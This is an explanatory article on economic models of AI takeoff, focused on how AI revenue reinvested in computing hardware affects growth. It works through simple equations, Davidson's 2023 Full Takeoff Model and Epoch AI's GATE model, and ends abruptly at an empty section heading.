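# Reinvesting AI output in computing power: what economic takeoff models say about runaway and shared growth

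## How AI output can pay for more computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computing hardware, mostly specialised chips in large data centres. Companies sell what the systems produce, such as software code or answers to customers' questions, and spend part of the income on more chips. With more chips they can build more capable systems and run more copies of them, which brings in more income. This is called the reinvestment loop, or by some economists the economic feedback loop. Under what conditions does it make growth speed up, rather than stay steady or die down? And does one company or country then pull away, or do all grow together?

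In a better-known loop, AI systems help with research that improves the next AI systems, without any need for new chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model both loops together in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and expect the economic one, in which AI output pays for more computing power, to be slower. That loop has more steps, because someone has to sell the output, order the hardware and wait for it to arrive.

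### Chips as capital

Computing hardware is a short-lived form of capital, which is economists' term for equipment that helps to produce other things. Depreciation is the fraction of capital that breaks down or goes out of date each year. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, puts depreciation at about 30% a year for computing hardware, well above the rate for ordinary capital.

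An AI company uses its hardware for training and inference. In training, a system learns from data by adjusting its parameters, often trillions of numbers. Training costs a fixed sum, after which the company can copy the finished system as often as it likes. Inference means running the finished system to do work, and every use takes computing time. In *GATE*, a bigger training run lets AI do more kinds of task, which raises the automation share f, the fraction of tasks that AI performs. More inference hardware puts more "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can do. Within limits, a company can trade computing power for training against computing power for inference. Using ten to a hundred times more at inference makes up for a training run a tenth of the size.

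Effective compute is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. The studies behind *GATE* found that the raw computing needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. A better algorithm upgrades every chip a company already owns, unlike a better chip design, which helps only with chips it has yet to buy.

Reinvesting profits in AI chips differs from ordinary reinvestment because the chips can replace workers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out that labor is the one major input to production that reinvestment cannot increase. A country can get more factories by spending more of its output on them, but it has no comparable way to get more adult workers. If an AI system can do a worker's job, a firm can buy the hardware to run another one. Labor then becomes accumulable, meaning that output can be turned into more of it.

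Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that for most of the last 10,000 years higher output increased the supply of labor. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again, so growth sped up. From about 1880, families had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link between output and the supply of labor. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. Davidson argues that AI labor could restore the link.

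### The simplest loop

Let K be the stock of hardware, in dollars, and let each dollar of hardware yield b dollars of output a year. The owners spend a fraction s of that output on new hardware (the reinvestment share), and a fraction d of the old stock drops out. Then

yearly change in K = sbK − dK

and dividing by K gives a growth rate of sb − d.

If s = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 0.3, hardware worth $100 million earns $100 million in a year. The owners spend $50 million of that on new chips and lose $30 million worth of old ones, so they end the year with hardware worth $120 million, a gain of 20%. With s = 0.7, the gain is 40%. After ten years at these rates, the stock of hardware is about 6 times its original size with s = 0.5 and about 29 times with s = 0.7. With s = 0.3, the purchases only replace what wears out, so the stock doesn't grow.

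Both stocks grow at a constant rate, which economists call balanced growth. The first, for example, grows 20% in year one and 20% in year ten. As long as b stays constant, the reinvestment share affects only the growth rate. Some models fix that share by a rule, while others leave it to a social planner, an imaginary decision maker who chooses all investment in the economy.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the same equation in their review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and interpret b as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Each new machine adds as much to machine production as the last one did, so depreciation never catches up with investment. Trammell and Korinek also show that if b keeps rising, the number of machines can double in one year and triple in the next. Better software and cheaper chips would raise b, while a fall in the price customers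 pay for AI work would lower it.

### When growth accelerates

A constant b is a strong assumption, because it means that the millionth chip earns as much as the first. To relax it, replace K in the output term by a power of K:

yearly change in K = sbK^p − dK

The exponent p is the elasticity of output with respect to hardware, meaning the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in hardware. It also gives the returns to scale. Doubling the hardware less than doubles output if p is below one, exactly doubles it if p is one, and more than doubles it if p is above one. The table keeps b = 1 and d = 0.3 and measures K in multiples of the starting stock, so with s = 0.5 hardware initially grows at 20% in all three cases.

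| Exponent p | Growth rate at the start (s = 0.5) | When the stock has doubled | When it has quadrupled | Where it leads with s = 0.5 | Where it leads with s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% | never gets there | stops at 2.8 times the starting stock | stops at 5.4 times |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% a year for good | 40% a year for good |
| 1.5 | 20% | 41% | 70% | infinite after 6.1 years | infinite after 3.7 years |

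In the first row, output grows more slowly than the stock, while depreciation grows in proportion to it. Depreciation therefore eventually absorbs all the reinvested output, and growth stops. Reinvesting more leads to a larger final stock but doesn't prevent growth from stopping. The last row shows hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises so fast that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponent determines whether there is such a date, and a higher s brings it forward.

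A loop with p above one does not always grow. At s = 0.2, the owners in the last row replace fewer chips than they lose, and a smaller stock earns less per chip, which makes the stock shrink further.

Few people take the infinity literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts growth into the same three cases and treats the infinite point as a warning that some factor outside the equations must come to govern growth before then. Ord also shows that the finite date depends on treating time as continuous. If every trip round a loop takes at least some minimum time, as it must when somebody has to manufacture and install the chips, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still accelerate, even very sharply, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

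In practice, p combines several links. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along the loop, which measure how much extra computing raises capability and how much extra capability raises output. With invented numbers, if 1% more computing raised capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raised revenue by 2%, the product would be one. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when the combined strength of the loops exceeds one, so a loop that is too weak alone can still push the combined strength above that threshold when the software-research loop runs beside it.

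### What pushes the exponent up or down

Diminishing returns are normal. In Davidson's version of the standard example, a factory that keeps adding machines without adding workers eventually has more machines than its workers can operate. Tasks that AI cannot do limit output in the same way. In the simplest task models, p equals the automation share, so a loop in which AI does 80% of the work has an exponent of 0.8 and slows down. The automation share needed for runaway growth is harder to calculate when several technologies improve at once.

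Natural resources have a similar effect. Trammell and Korinek consider a fully automated economy in which land takes 5% of income. Capital accumulation alone cannot sustain growth there, so lasting growth requires technical progress. But each percentage point of progress adds 20 points of output growth (1 divided by 0.05), compared with about 1.5 points today. Growth in such an economy would be fast but would not accelerate.

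Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives an argument for an exponent of exactly one. Once AI can do all the work that is essential for growth, output becomes linear in computing resources and grows at the same rate. Restrepo finds no explosion even when AI also does the science, but this result depends partly on the assumption that the growth of computing is set outside the model. If output paid for the computing, the linear relation would become the simplest feedback loop.

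Economists worked out much of this long before current AI. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson adapted a standard growth model so that computers take over human jobs once they become cheap enough. Hanson assumed that population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, world output grows 4.3% a year before machine intelligence and 45% a year after it, which is fast enough to double output every 18 months.

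Most of the jump comes from the falling price of computers. Before the change, the lower price affects only an input with a weight of 0.02 in production. Afterwards, it affects both that input and labor, which have a joint weight of 0.27. Reinvestment accounts for the rest. It multiplies each outside improvement by about 2.1 before the change and 4.3 after. The multiplier rises because output can now buy the workers too.

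Hanson's 45% growth rate is constant by design. The model has diminishing returns to all inputs together, which rules out acceleration, and technical progress comes from outside it. It also leaves out depreciation, which raises the growth rate. In a variant where Hanson let technology improve with production experience, small changes mattered a great deal near the boundary between steady and accelerating growth. Lowering the weight of human labor from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to replace steady growth with a growth rate that climbed without end.

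Erdil and Besiroglu argue that full automation would put the economy on the far side of it. They write output as

Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology and K now covers all the capital in the economy, AI workers included. β gives the returns to adding more capital with technology unchanged. Technology improves through research, which output also pays for, but ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, written r, are the percentage by which technology improves in the long run for each 1% of extra research effort. For the US economy Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, from earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

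Growth is hyperbolic when r + β > 1. Roughly, if capital and research spending both rise by 1%, output rises by β% from the extra capital and eventually by another r% from better technology. When the total exceeds 1%, each round of reinvestment yields proportionally more than the one before. Doubling every factory, office and AI worker should double output, which suggests that β = 1 and r + β = 1.32. With the same r, the condition holds as long as β is above 0.68.

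This margin is the strongest part of the case, but it depends on uncertain values of β and r. Nobody has observed β in an economy without human labor, and the estimate of r comes from a century in which people did the research. Limits on land or energy could also lower β. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that energy use could rise about a thousandfold and built-up land a hundredfold, and they think such inputs are unlikely to block the growth they envision.

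Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not require increasing returns. If the hardware and electricity needed to match one human worker cost $15,000 and returns are constant, world output would grow 30% a year if people saved about 20% of it. They would have to save about 40% if hardware depreciates at the rate used in *GATE*. The $15,000 figure depends on a guess about how much computing it takes to match the human brain. If it takes ten times as much, people would have to save everything they produce, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that 30% growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

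The two arguments lead to different kinds of growth, but both can be called "explosive". Erdil and Besiroglu use the word for any growth above 30% a year, which can include steady growth from a loop with constant returns. Other writers use it only for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. After weighing the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given AI that can do nearly all work.

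### The world's loop and one firm's loop

Cunningham and colleagues note that output in their model can stand for either world GDP or the revenue of one AI firm. But the parameters differ between the two cases, and much confusion comes from applying conclusions about one to the other.

One firm can usually buy more chips without changing their price much, but the whole world can't, because someone has to build more factories first. *GATE* therefore includes adjustment costs for the world economy. These are the extra costs of expanding a stock of equipment quickly, and they rise more than proportionally with the pace of expansion.

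Revenue differs even more between a single firm and the whole industry. Suppose customers spend a fixed $100 billion a year on AI, divided among firms in proportion to their computing power. A firm with a tenth of the computing power earns $10 billion. If it doubles its hardware while its rivals add none, its revenue rises to about $18 billion, so its returns from reinvestment look nearly constant. If every firm doubles its hardware, none of them earns more. The exponent relating revenue to computing power is therefore about 0.9 for the small firm and zero for the industry, and the firm's exponent falls as its market share grows.

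The world can also gain more than the AI firm does. When a drug company uses an AI system to find a medicine, world output rises, but most of the gain may go to the drug company and its patients, while the AI firm collects only its fee. Rivals may also pick up the firm's technical advances, which helps the world's loop and narrows the firm's lead. However, a firm can spend more on hardware than it earns for as long as investors will lend it the difference, which the world as a whole can't do because it has no one to borrow from.

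An accelerating world economy and a runaway firm can therefore each occur without the other. Even under steady growth, one actor can pull ahead of another. If two actors start equal and differ only in that one reinvests 50% of its output and the other 70%, the second will have almost five times as much hardware after ten years. If they reinvest the same share on the same terms, the ratio of their hardware stays constant.

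Whether a real firm can keep such a lead growing depends on how its revenue changes with its computing power, which is still poorly understood. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the companies that train the largest models can keep increasing their computing power exponentially, as they have so far, only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the expense. If revenue levels off, the gap in computing power between them and smaller developers may start to shrink.

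## The Full Takeoff Model of 2023: spending that follows a set rule

The Full Takeoff Model was the first detailed model of AI takeoff built around computing power. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, designed it to estimate how long takeoff would last. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. It weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that firms could make the switch within a year. Automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year. AI that can perform all cognitive tasks is artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

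Some parts of the Full Takeoff Model came from earlier work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system, and projected hardware, software and spending along fairly steady trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argued that AI would speed up its own improvement but made no quantitative predictions. Davidson replaced Cotra's hardware and software trends with research that speeds up as funding and AI labor increase.

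Epoch AI wrote the model's code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where visitors could enter their own parameters and see the results. In the 2023 model, spending on chips and research grows at rates that Davidson fixed in advance. Its nearest successor, Epoch AI's *GATE*, adds adjustment costs and has a social planner choose how much to invest.

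### The effective compute gap

Davidson measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020, and that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32, one ten-thousandth as much. The largest known training run in July 2022 used about 3 × 10^24.

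The evidence for a gap of this size is thin. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times more computing than training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller number. In Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. If each further 10% added the same amount, a brain ten times the size would gain about 110 points, enough to cover most of the range of human work. An AI model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times more computing to train, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

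The brain comparison probably understates the gap, because AI's abilities are much more uneven than people's. A pocket calculator multiplies seven-digit numbers better than anyone, and AI may master some jobs long before others. But it is often impractical to automate only part of a job. If firms have to wait until AI can do nearly all of it, the first 20% of tasks will be automated late and the rest soon after. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude but found anything from one to eight plausible.

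How long the crossing takes depends on three quantities that multiply together:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars

Suppose, for illustration, that each year software becomes 2.5 times as efficient, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, and developers triple what they spend on the largest run. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 a year, and takes about 3.9 years to grow 10,000-fold. If spending stayed constant, the yearly factor would be 3.5 and the same growth would take 7.4 years. But after 3.9 years of tripling, the largest run costs 74 times as much as it did at the start, so the faster timeline depends heavily on where the money and chips come from.

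### One time step

At each step of the simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can perform. Automating a task also requires enough computing power worldwide to replace everyone who does it, though in practice this is rarely the constraint. Together, these two conditions determine the automation share f.

Three production functions come next, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Epoch AI's mathematical summary, each combines capital K, labor L and effective compute C. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives simplified versions:

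goods = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

hardware research = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

software research = L^(1−f) × C^f

The exponents are elasticities, so extra computing adds nothing to the output of goods at f = 0, while at f = 1, 1% more computing raises it by 0.5% and people's work no longer affects it. AI cannot replace capital. The simplified software equation leaves capital out, but in the full model the chips that researchers need for experiments play the same role.

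These versions are too generous to AI, because they let unlimited computing on some tasks make up for too little work on the others. The full model uses a different form for combining tasks:

output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where x is the work that goes into each task. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes tasks poor substitutes for one another. Suppose AI takes over half of them. People can now put twice as much work into each remaining task, so output doubles as long as AI keeps pace. Adding still more AI helps less and less, and even with an unlimited amount output would rise only eightfold. In general the gain lies between 1/(1−f) and 1/(1−f)^3, so automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95.

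Capital is another limit. Davidson guessed that if AI did all cognitive work and the world had unlimited AI workers but no additional equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold.

Part of the output then goes into new chips. With Y for world output, s for the reinvestment share and h for FLOP per dollar,

next year's computing stock = this year's stock + s × Y × h

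This equation describes the reinvestment loop. Some of the enlarged stock of computing power goes to the largest training run, some runs AI systems that do hardware and software research, and the rest is used to produce goods. After investors notice AI, the share used for software research rises quickly to a ceiling, which is 10% in one of Davidson's documents and 20% in another.

The research done during the step also improves h and the software. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about 5.2 times, and each doubling of software research doubles software efficiency 1.25 times. Better software, cheaper computing and more chips make the next training run larger, which raises f, and the calculation repeats.

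### The investment rule

Spending follows existing trends until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Davidson assumes that governments and companies then "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic value and increase spending as fast as they can. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year instead of about 4%, and spending on software research grows 25% instead of about 20%. Worldwide spending on chips grows 22% a year. These rates compound continuously, so 22% amounts to 25% growth over a full year.

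Davidson expected supply to be the bottleneck. In 2022 nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips, because Nvidia, the leading seller, took in only about $10 billion from data centers. Davidson therefore based the 22% on how fast industries have expanded production. Revenue at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had grown 14% to 29% a year, and munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, it would grow 14% to 35% a year. Davidson called the estimates in this part "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

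The largest training run also takes a growing share of the world's chips, but the figures for that growth are inconsistent. Davidson's summary says the share triples each year but gives a growth rate of 72%, which is only a doubling with continuous compounding. The full report gives 75% in one place and 110%, which is a tripling, in another. The share stops rising at about 10% of the world's computing, equivalent to using 30% of all chips on one run for four months.

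The model caps total spending on chips at 10% of world output. Davidson reasoned that wages make up about 60% of output today, and that chips doing the work of human brains might earn a similar share. He lowered the figure to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI work will be cheaper. The cap on hardware research spending is 3% of world output in the full report and 1% in the summary. The simulations typically reach AGI before chip spending hits its cap.

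Under this rule, AI's earnings have little effect on chip spending. Without AI, world output in the model grows about 3% a year, so for chip spending to grow 22% a year, the reinvestment share must rise about 19% a year. The share rises at that rate however much AI earns, so AI sales affect chip spending only by making the whole economy grow faster. If AI lifts economic growth from 3% to 5%, chip spending grows 24% a year instead of 22%. Davidson considered this conservative, since a world short of chips would probably use AI to build chip factories first.

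### Where the acceleration comes from

In the simplified goods equation, the exponents on capital and computing add up to 0.5 + 0.5f. Output can buy both, so this sum corresponds to the exponent p of the simplest loop. It reaches one only when f = 1. If technology were fixed and a constant share of output were reinvested, the goods sector alone would therefore never produce more than balanced growth.

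Growth accelerates because research makes each dollar buy more computing and each chip do more work. Once AI does all the software research, better software immediately provides more AI researchers. If the returns to research, r, are above one, each doubling of software efficiency then comes faster than the last, even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson's estimate of r is 1.25, only slightly above one. Davidson started with 2.5, the figure from image recognition, where efficiency had grown 52% a year while research spending grew about 20%, and halved it, expecting progress toward AGI to be slower than progress on a well-measured benchmark. The simulations used values from 0.8 to 5, so in some of them software research could not sustain acceleration on its own.

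Hardware exceeds the threshold by a much wider margin. Capital does 30% of the tasks in hardware research, so the relevant product is 0.7 × 5.2, or about 3.6. The 5.2 comes from graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 and is far above the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for technology in the US economy as a whole. But better designs improve only newly made chips, which slows this loop however high its returns. Davidson also lowers r toward zero as hardware and software approach physical limits, so the acceleration cannot continue forever.

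Faster growth in research spending also takes years to noticeably affect progress, because progress depends on all the research done so far. When annual growth in hardware research spending rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. At first, FLOP per dollar therefore keeps doubling about every three years.

### What the model predicted in 2023

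Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each parameter from a range between a cautious and an aggressive value. In Davidson's summary, the median simulated takeoff lasted 2.9 years, but a tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth more than 12.5. The median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. The run published with the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* had a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045.

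The median doubling times, in years, show how sharply growth picked up toward the end:

| Time left until AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Davidson thought the last row too fast, because in the model firms put AI to use as soon as it can do a task.

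The dates depended heavily on Cotra's estimates of how much computation AGI would need. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

### Spending or automated research

Davidson's intermediate results show roughly how much each contributed. A simple calculation with growing budgets but no help from AI gave a takeoff of about eight years. Just after the wake-up, spending on the largest training run grows at about 97% a year, FLOP per dollar at about 23% and software at 31%. Spending therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth in effective compute. Most of this spending growth comes from moving existing chips into one run, which soon reaches its limit. After that, spending grows at 22% a year and accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in effective compute.

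In the full model, which has more bottlenecks, takeoff lasted about 12 years without automation and about five with it. The median across all simulations was shorter, at about three years, mainly because many of them had a smaller gap or had AI automating research earlier than other work.

Most of the speed-up from automation came through research. In the simplified equations, AI adds more to research growth than rising human research spending does once AI performs about 25% of tasks. AI also raises chip spending by enlarging the economy, but this effect exceeds the assumed 22% growth only once AI performs about 45% of tasks. Bottlenecks raise both thresholds. The feedback loop through sales and chip purchases is therefore the weakest in the model, and most of the growth in chip budgets early in takeoff is assumed.

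Spending matters more if the gap is small. Without any automation, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take only two or three years to cross, because moving more of the world's chips into the largest training run could cover half the gap.

Davidson also varied one parameter at a time to see which changed the length of takeoff most. The computing needed to train AGI had the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel (doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress), and the returns to software research. No growth rate of spending was among the top seven. However, the ranking partly reflects how wide a range Davidson gave each parameter, and the computing needed to train AGI affects takeoff partly through spending. If AGI needs little computing to train, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when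 takeoff begins, so developers can enlarge it very quickly by spending more.

If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. Useful but weaker AI arrives earlier, so it has more time to speed up research before AGI.

### Investment without a profit motive

Davidson listed the treatment of investment among the model's main limitations. The model does not represent anyone's incentives to pay for a training run, and Davidson described the assumptions used instead as "hacky". In the model, spending would keep growing even if AI companies captured too little of the value they create. Davidson acknowledged that in a real market, this problem might leave companies unable to raise money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion, even after many investors had recognized AI's potential.

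This objection is serious for any use of the model to study reinvestment, because the model calculates what happens if budgets grow at a given rate without testing whether AI would earn enough to justify them. The assumed growth could also be too low. Davidson worried that a smooth 17% growth rate for hardware research was too cautious, because investors might double their spending in one jump.

The model also assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to new ones at once and that training data is never scarce, both of which may make its takeoff too fast. But it leaves out AI research on technologies other than chips and software, which would make the economy grow faster. After weighing such points, Davidson kept his median estimate of three years for takeoff but widened the range, with a one-in-ten chance of less than about four months and the same chance of more than 20 years.

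The model also treats the whole world as one economy. There is one stock of chips and one largest training run, and every firm can use the resulting AI at once, so no country or company can pull ahead of another. Yet in Davidson's own example of a very fast takeoff, a single large actor makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's chips and trains a system with 100 times more computing than any before it. The equations represent this as an increase in the share of the world's chips devoted to the largest run, whoever owns it. Davidson examined competition between countries and companies in later work.

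## Epoch AI's GATE: a planner chooses how much to invest

In Davidson's 2023 model, chip spending grows at a fixed rate almost regardless of what AI earns. In *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, a social planner chooses how much to spend. Every year the planner divides world output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories and buildings. The planner also divides the world's computing power between training and inference.

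The planner aims to make a typical household as well off as possible over time, with later years counting for less. Epoch AI solves this numerically, using a program that starts from a guess at 160 years of choices and adjusts them until it finds no further improvement. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do all work and how much computing that will take.

### What a dollar of hardware spending buys

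Suppose the planner spends one dollar on AI hardware in 2025. At about $40,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip, a dollar should buy computing power of about 10^18 FLOP a year. The world's stock of hardware, Q, follows the same rule as in the simplest loop:

yearly change in Q = H × I − 0.3 × Q

H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, and I is the value of the new hardware at ordinary prices. The depreciation rate of 30% comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose graphics chips failed after about 2.8 years on average.

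But the planner has to pay more than ordinary prices, because the chip industry cannot expand quickly. With adjustment costs, the bill for the new hardware is

spending = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × H × I ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

where H × I ÷ Q is the new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock. The parameter a determines how soon the extra costs become serious. Epoch AI set it at two years, since a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs rise. It is 2 for ordinary capital, and Epoch AI chose 4 for AI hardware, with a range of 3 to 5, because the supply chain for chips is unusually hard to expand. No measurement lies behind the 4.

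With these values, the formula gives the following costs:

| New hardware as a share of the stock | Growth after depreciation | Average cost of $1 of hardware | Cost of the last $1 of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | $2.31 | $4.10 |
| 50% | 20% | $3.75 | $8.00 |
| 80% | 50% | $6.98 | $17.58 |
| 130% | 100% | $16.05 | $46.66 |

In a year when the stock grows 20%, the average dollar therefore buys only 27 cents' worth of hardware. Oddly, even replacing old chips costs more than twice the ordinary price. The $40,000 figure comes from a market that was already growing fast, so the model probably double-counts some of the scarcity.

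Adjustment costs slow the loop without lowering its exponent p, because they depend on the size of purchases relative to the stock. A world with twice as much hardware can add twice as much for twice the money. But to raise new hardware from 50% to 100% of the stock, the planner has to spend more than five times as much.

The dollar could also go into research. For hardware,

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × (room left for improvement)

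where R is yearly research spending. The exponent φ makes progress harder as chips improve, and λ determines how much extra money helps. Epoch AI set λ at 0.14, so ten times the budget makes progress only 38% faster at first. The constant θ fits the equation to the pace of 2025, when a dollar bought 27.5% more computing each year. Software efficiency, S, follows the same kind of equation and starts out growing 70% a year.

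The last factor falls from one to zero, in proportion to the logarithm of progress, as technology approaches a technical limit. Epoch AI set this limit at 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. Once software is 100 times as efficient as it was in 2025, it improves half as fast as it would without a limit.

The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by φ. The values in the *GATE* paper imply returns of about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. Epoch AI's online documentation lists 5.2 and 1.25, the same figures that Davidson used. The figures differ because the paper multiplies λ, but not φ, by 0.35 to convert extra money into extra research labor. For software, 1.25 is therefore the return to more research labor, and 0.44 is the return to more money.

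For a planner who invests money, the lower figures seem more appropriate. If software research budgets grew 20% a year, software would in the long run improve about 9% a year at the lower value and 25% at the higher one. It is unclear which values the published simulations used. The discrepancy matters because Epoch AI counts these returns among the most important parameters.

Effective compute is the hardware stock multiplied by software efficiency. Epoch AI also caps the hardware stock at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because computers give off heat and the Earth can shed only so much of it. The world had about 10^28 FLOP a year available for AI at the start of 2025, so the cap has no effect for a long time.

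### From computing power to output

The planner puts some of the effective compute into a single training run that never ends. Real developers train many separate models, but their runs have grown so fast that the latest ones account for most of the total. With C for the size of the run in FLOP and logarithms to base 10, the automation share is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − 30.6) ÷ (36.5 − 30.6)

The share of work AI can do, f, stays at 10% below 10^30.6 FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to f. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper end of the range comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain, and Epoch AI says it has only weak evidence for the lower end.

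Extra inference can substitute for a training run up to about 300 times larger than the actual one, but by default each tenfold increase in the size of the run it replaces multiplies the computing needed per task by 100. A larger training run therefore reduces the computing AI needs for a task as well as making it more capable.

The rest of the effective compute runs digital workers. On the easiest task, a digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year, a figure based on early software for reading printed characters. On the hardest it needs 10^24. Epoch AI started from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and raised it about thirtyfold because the brain is so efficient. At 2025 prices, and without adjustment costs, the hardware for one digital worker costs a tenth of a cent on the easiest task and $1 million on the hardest. In the last step,

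Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

where Y is world output, W is the combined work of people and AI, K is ordinary capital and A is a constant. GATE combines tasks into W with the same formula as Davidson's model but sets ρ to −0.65, which makes tasks slightly poorer substitutes. The planner then divides the new output among the five uses, and the loop begins again.

Epoch AI inferred the starting value of f, the automation share, from the share of world output that goes to computing. Computing took about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, and in the model that much spending is worthwhile when 10% of tasks are automated. A tenth of tasks can take up only a thousandth of output because tasks in the model are poor substitutes, so people do not buy much more of a task when it becomes cheap. With ρ at −0.65, a task that AI performs at a thousandth of the human cost takes only about 7% as much spending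 as one that people still do.

As a check, Epoch AI cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) mock the 10% as a number from nowhere. Their criticism is too harsh, but the 10% does depend on guesses about how much computing each task needs, and even the spending figure is uncertain. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts chip sales alone at 0.4% of world output in 2005.

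### Why the planner invests before AI earns much

Suppose AI companies could spend only what AI earned. If hardware worth $100 billion brought in $100 billion a year and they reinvested all of it, adjustment costs would leave them with $37 billion of new hardware. They would lose $30 billion of old hardware that year, so the stock would grow by only 7%. To make it grow 70%, they would have to spend $1 trillion, ten times their revenue. GATE's planner can spend that much because it controls the whole world's output.

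The planner is willing to spend that much because the eventual payoff is so large. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, both worked on the model. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), they note that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that fully automated AI would do work worth much of that sum.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending an extra $10 trillion now would bring full automation forward from year 16 to year 15, and that the extra year is worth $50 trillion. If the planner discounts the future at 9% a year, that $50 trillion is worth about $14 trillion today, so the planner should spend the money. At 12%, it is worth only about $9 trillion, so it is better to wait.

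In models of this kind, the discount rate rises with growth, because an extra dollar matters less to a household once it is richer. GATE's default settings put the rate at 5% plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption, or about 9% when consumption grows 3% a year and 34% when it grows 20%. The planner therefore has good reason to invest heavily before growth takes off, but less reason to do so afterward.

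Adjustment costs are another reason to start early. Building up a stock of chips over ten years is much cheaper than doing it in two, and each chip already in place makes adding more cheaper. Much of the early hardware will wear out before full automation arrives, but the gains from training and research will last.

Investors who fund AI companies ahead of their revenue do much the same on a smaller scale. But each of them needs to get the money back from a particular company, while gains anywhere in the world can justify the investment GATE's planner makes.

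### What the simulations showed

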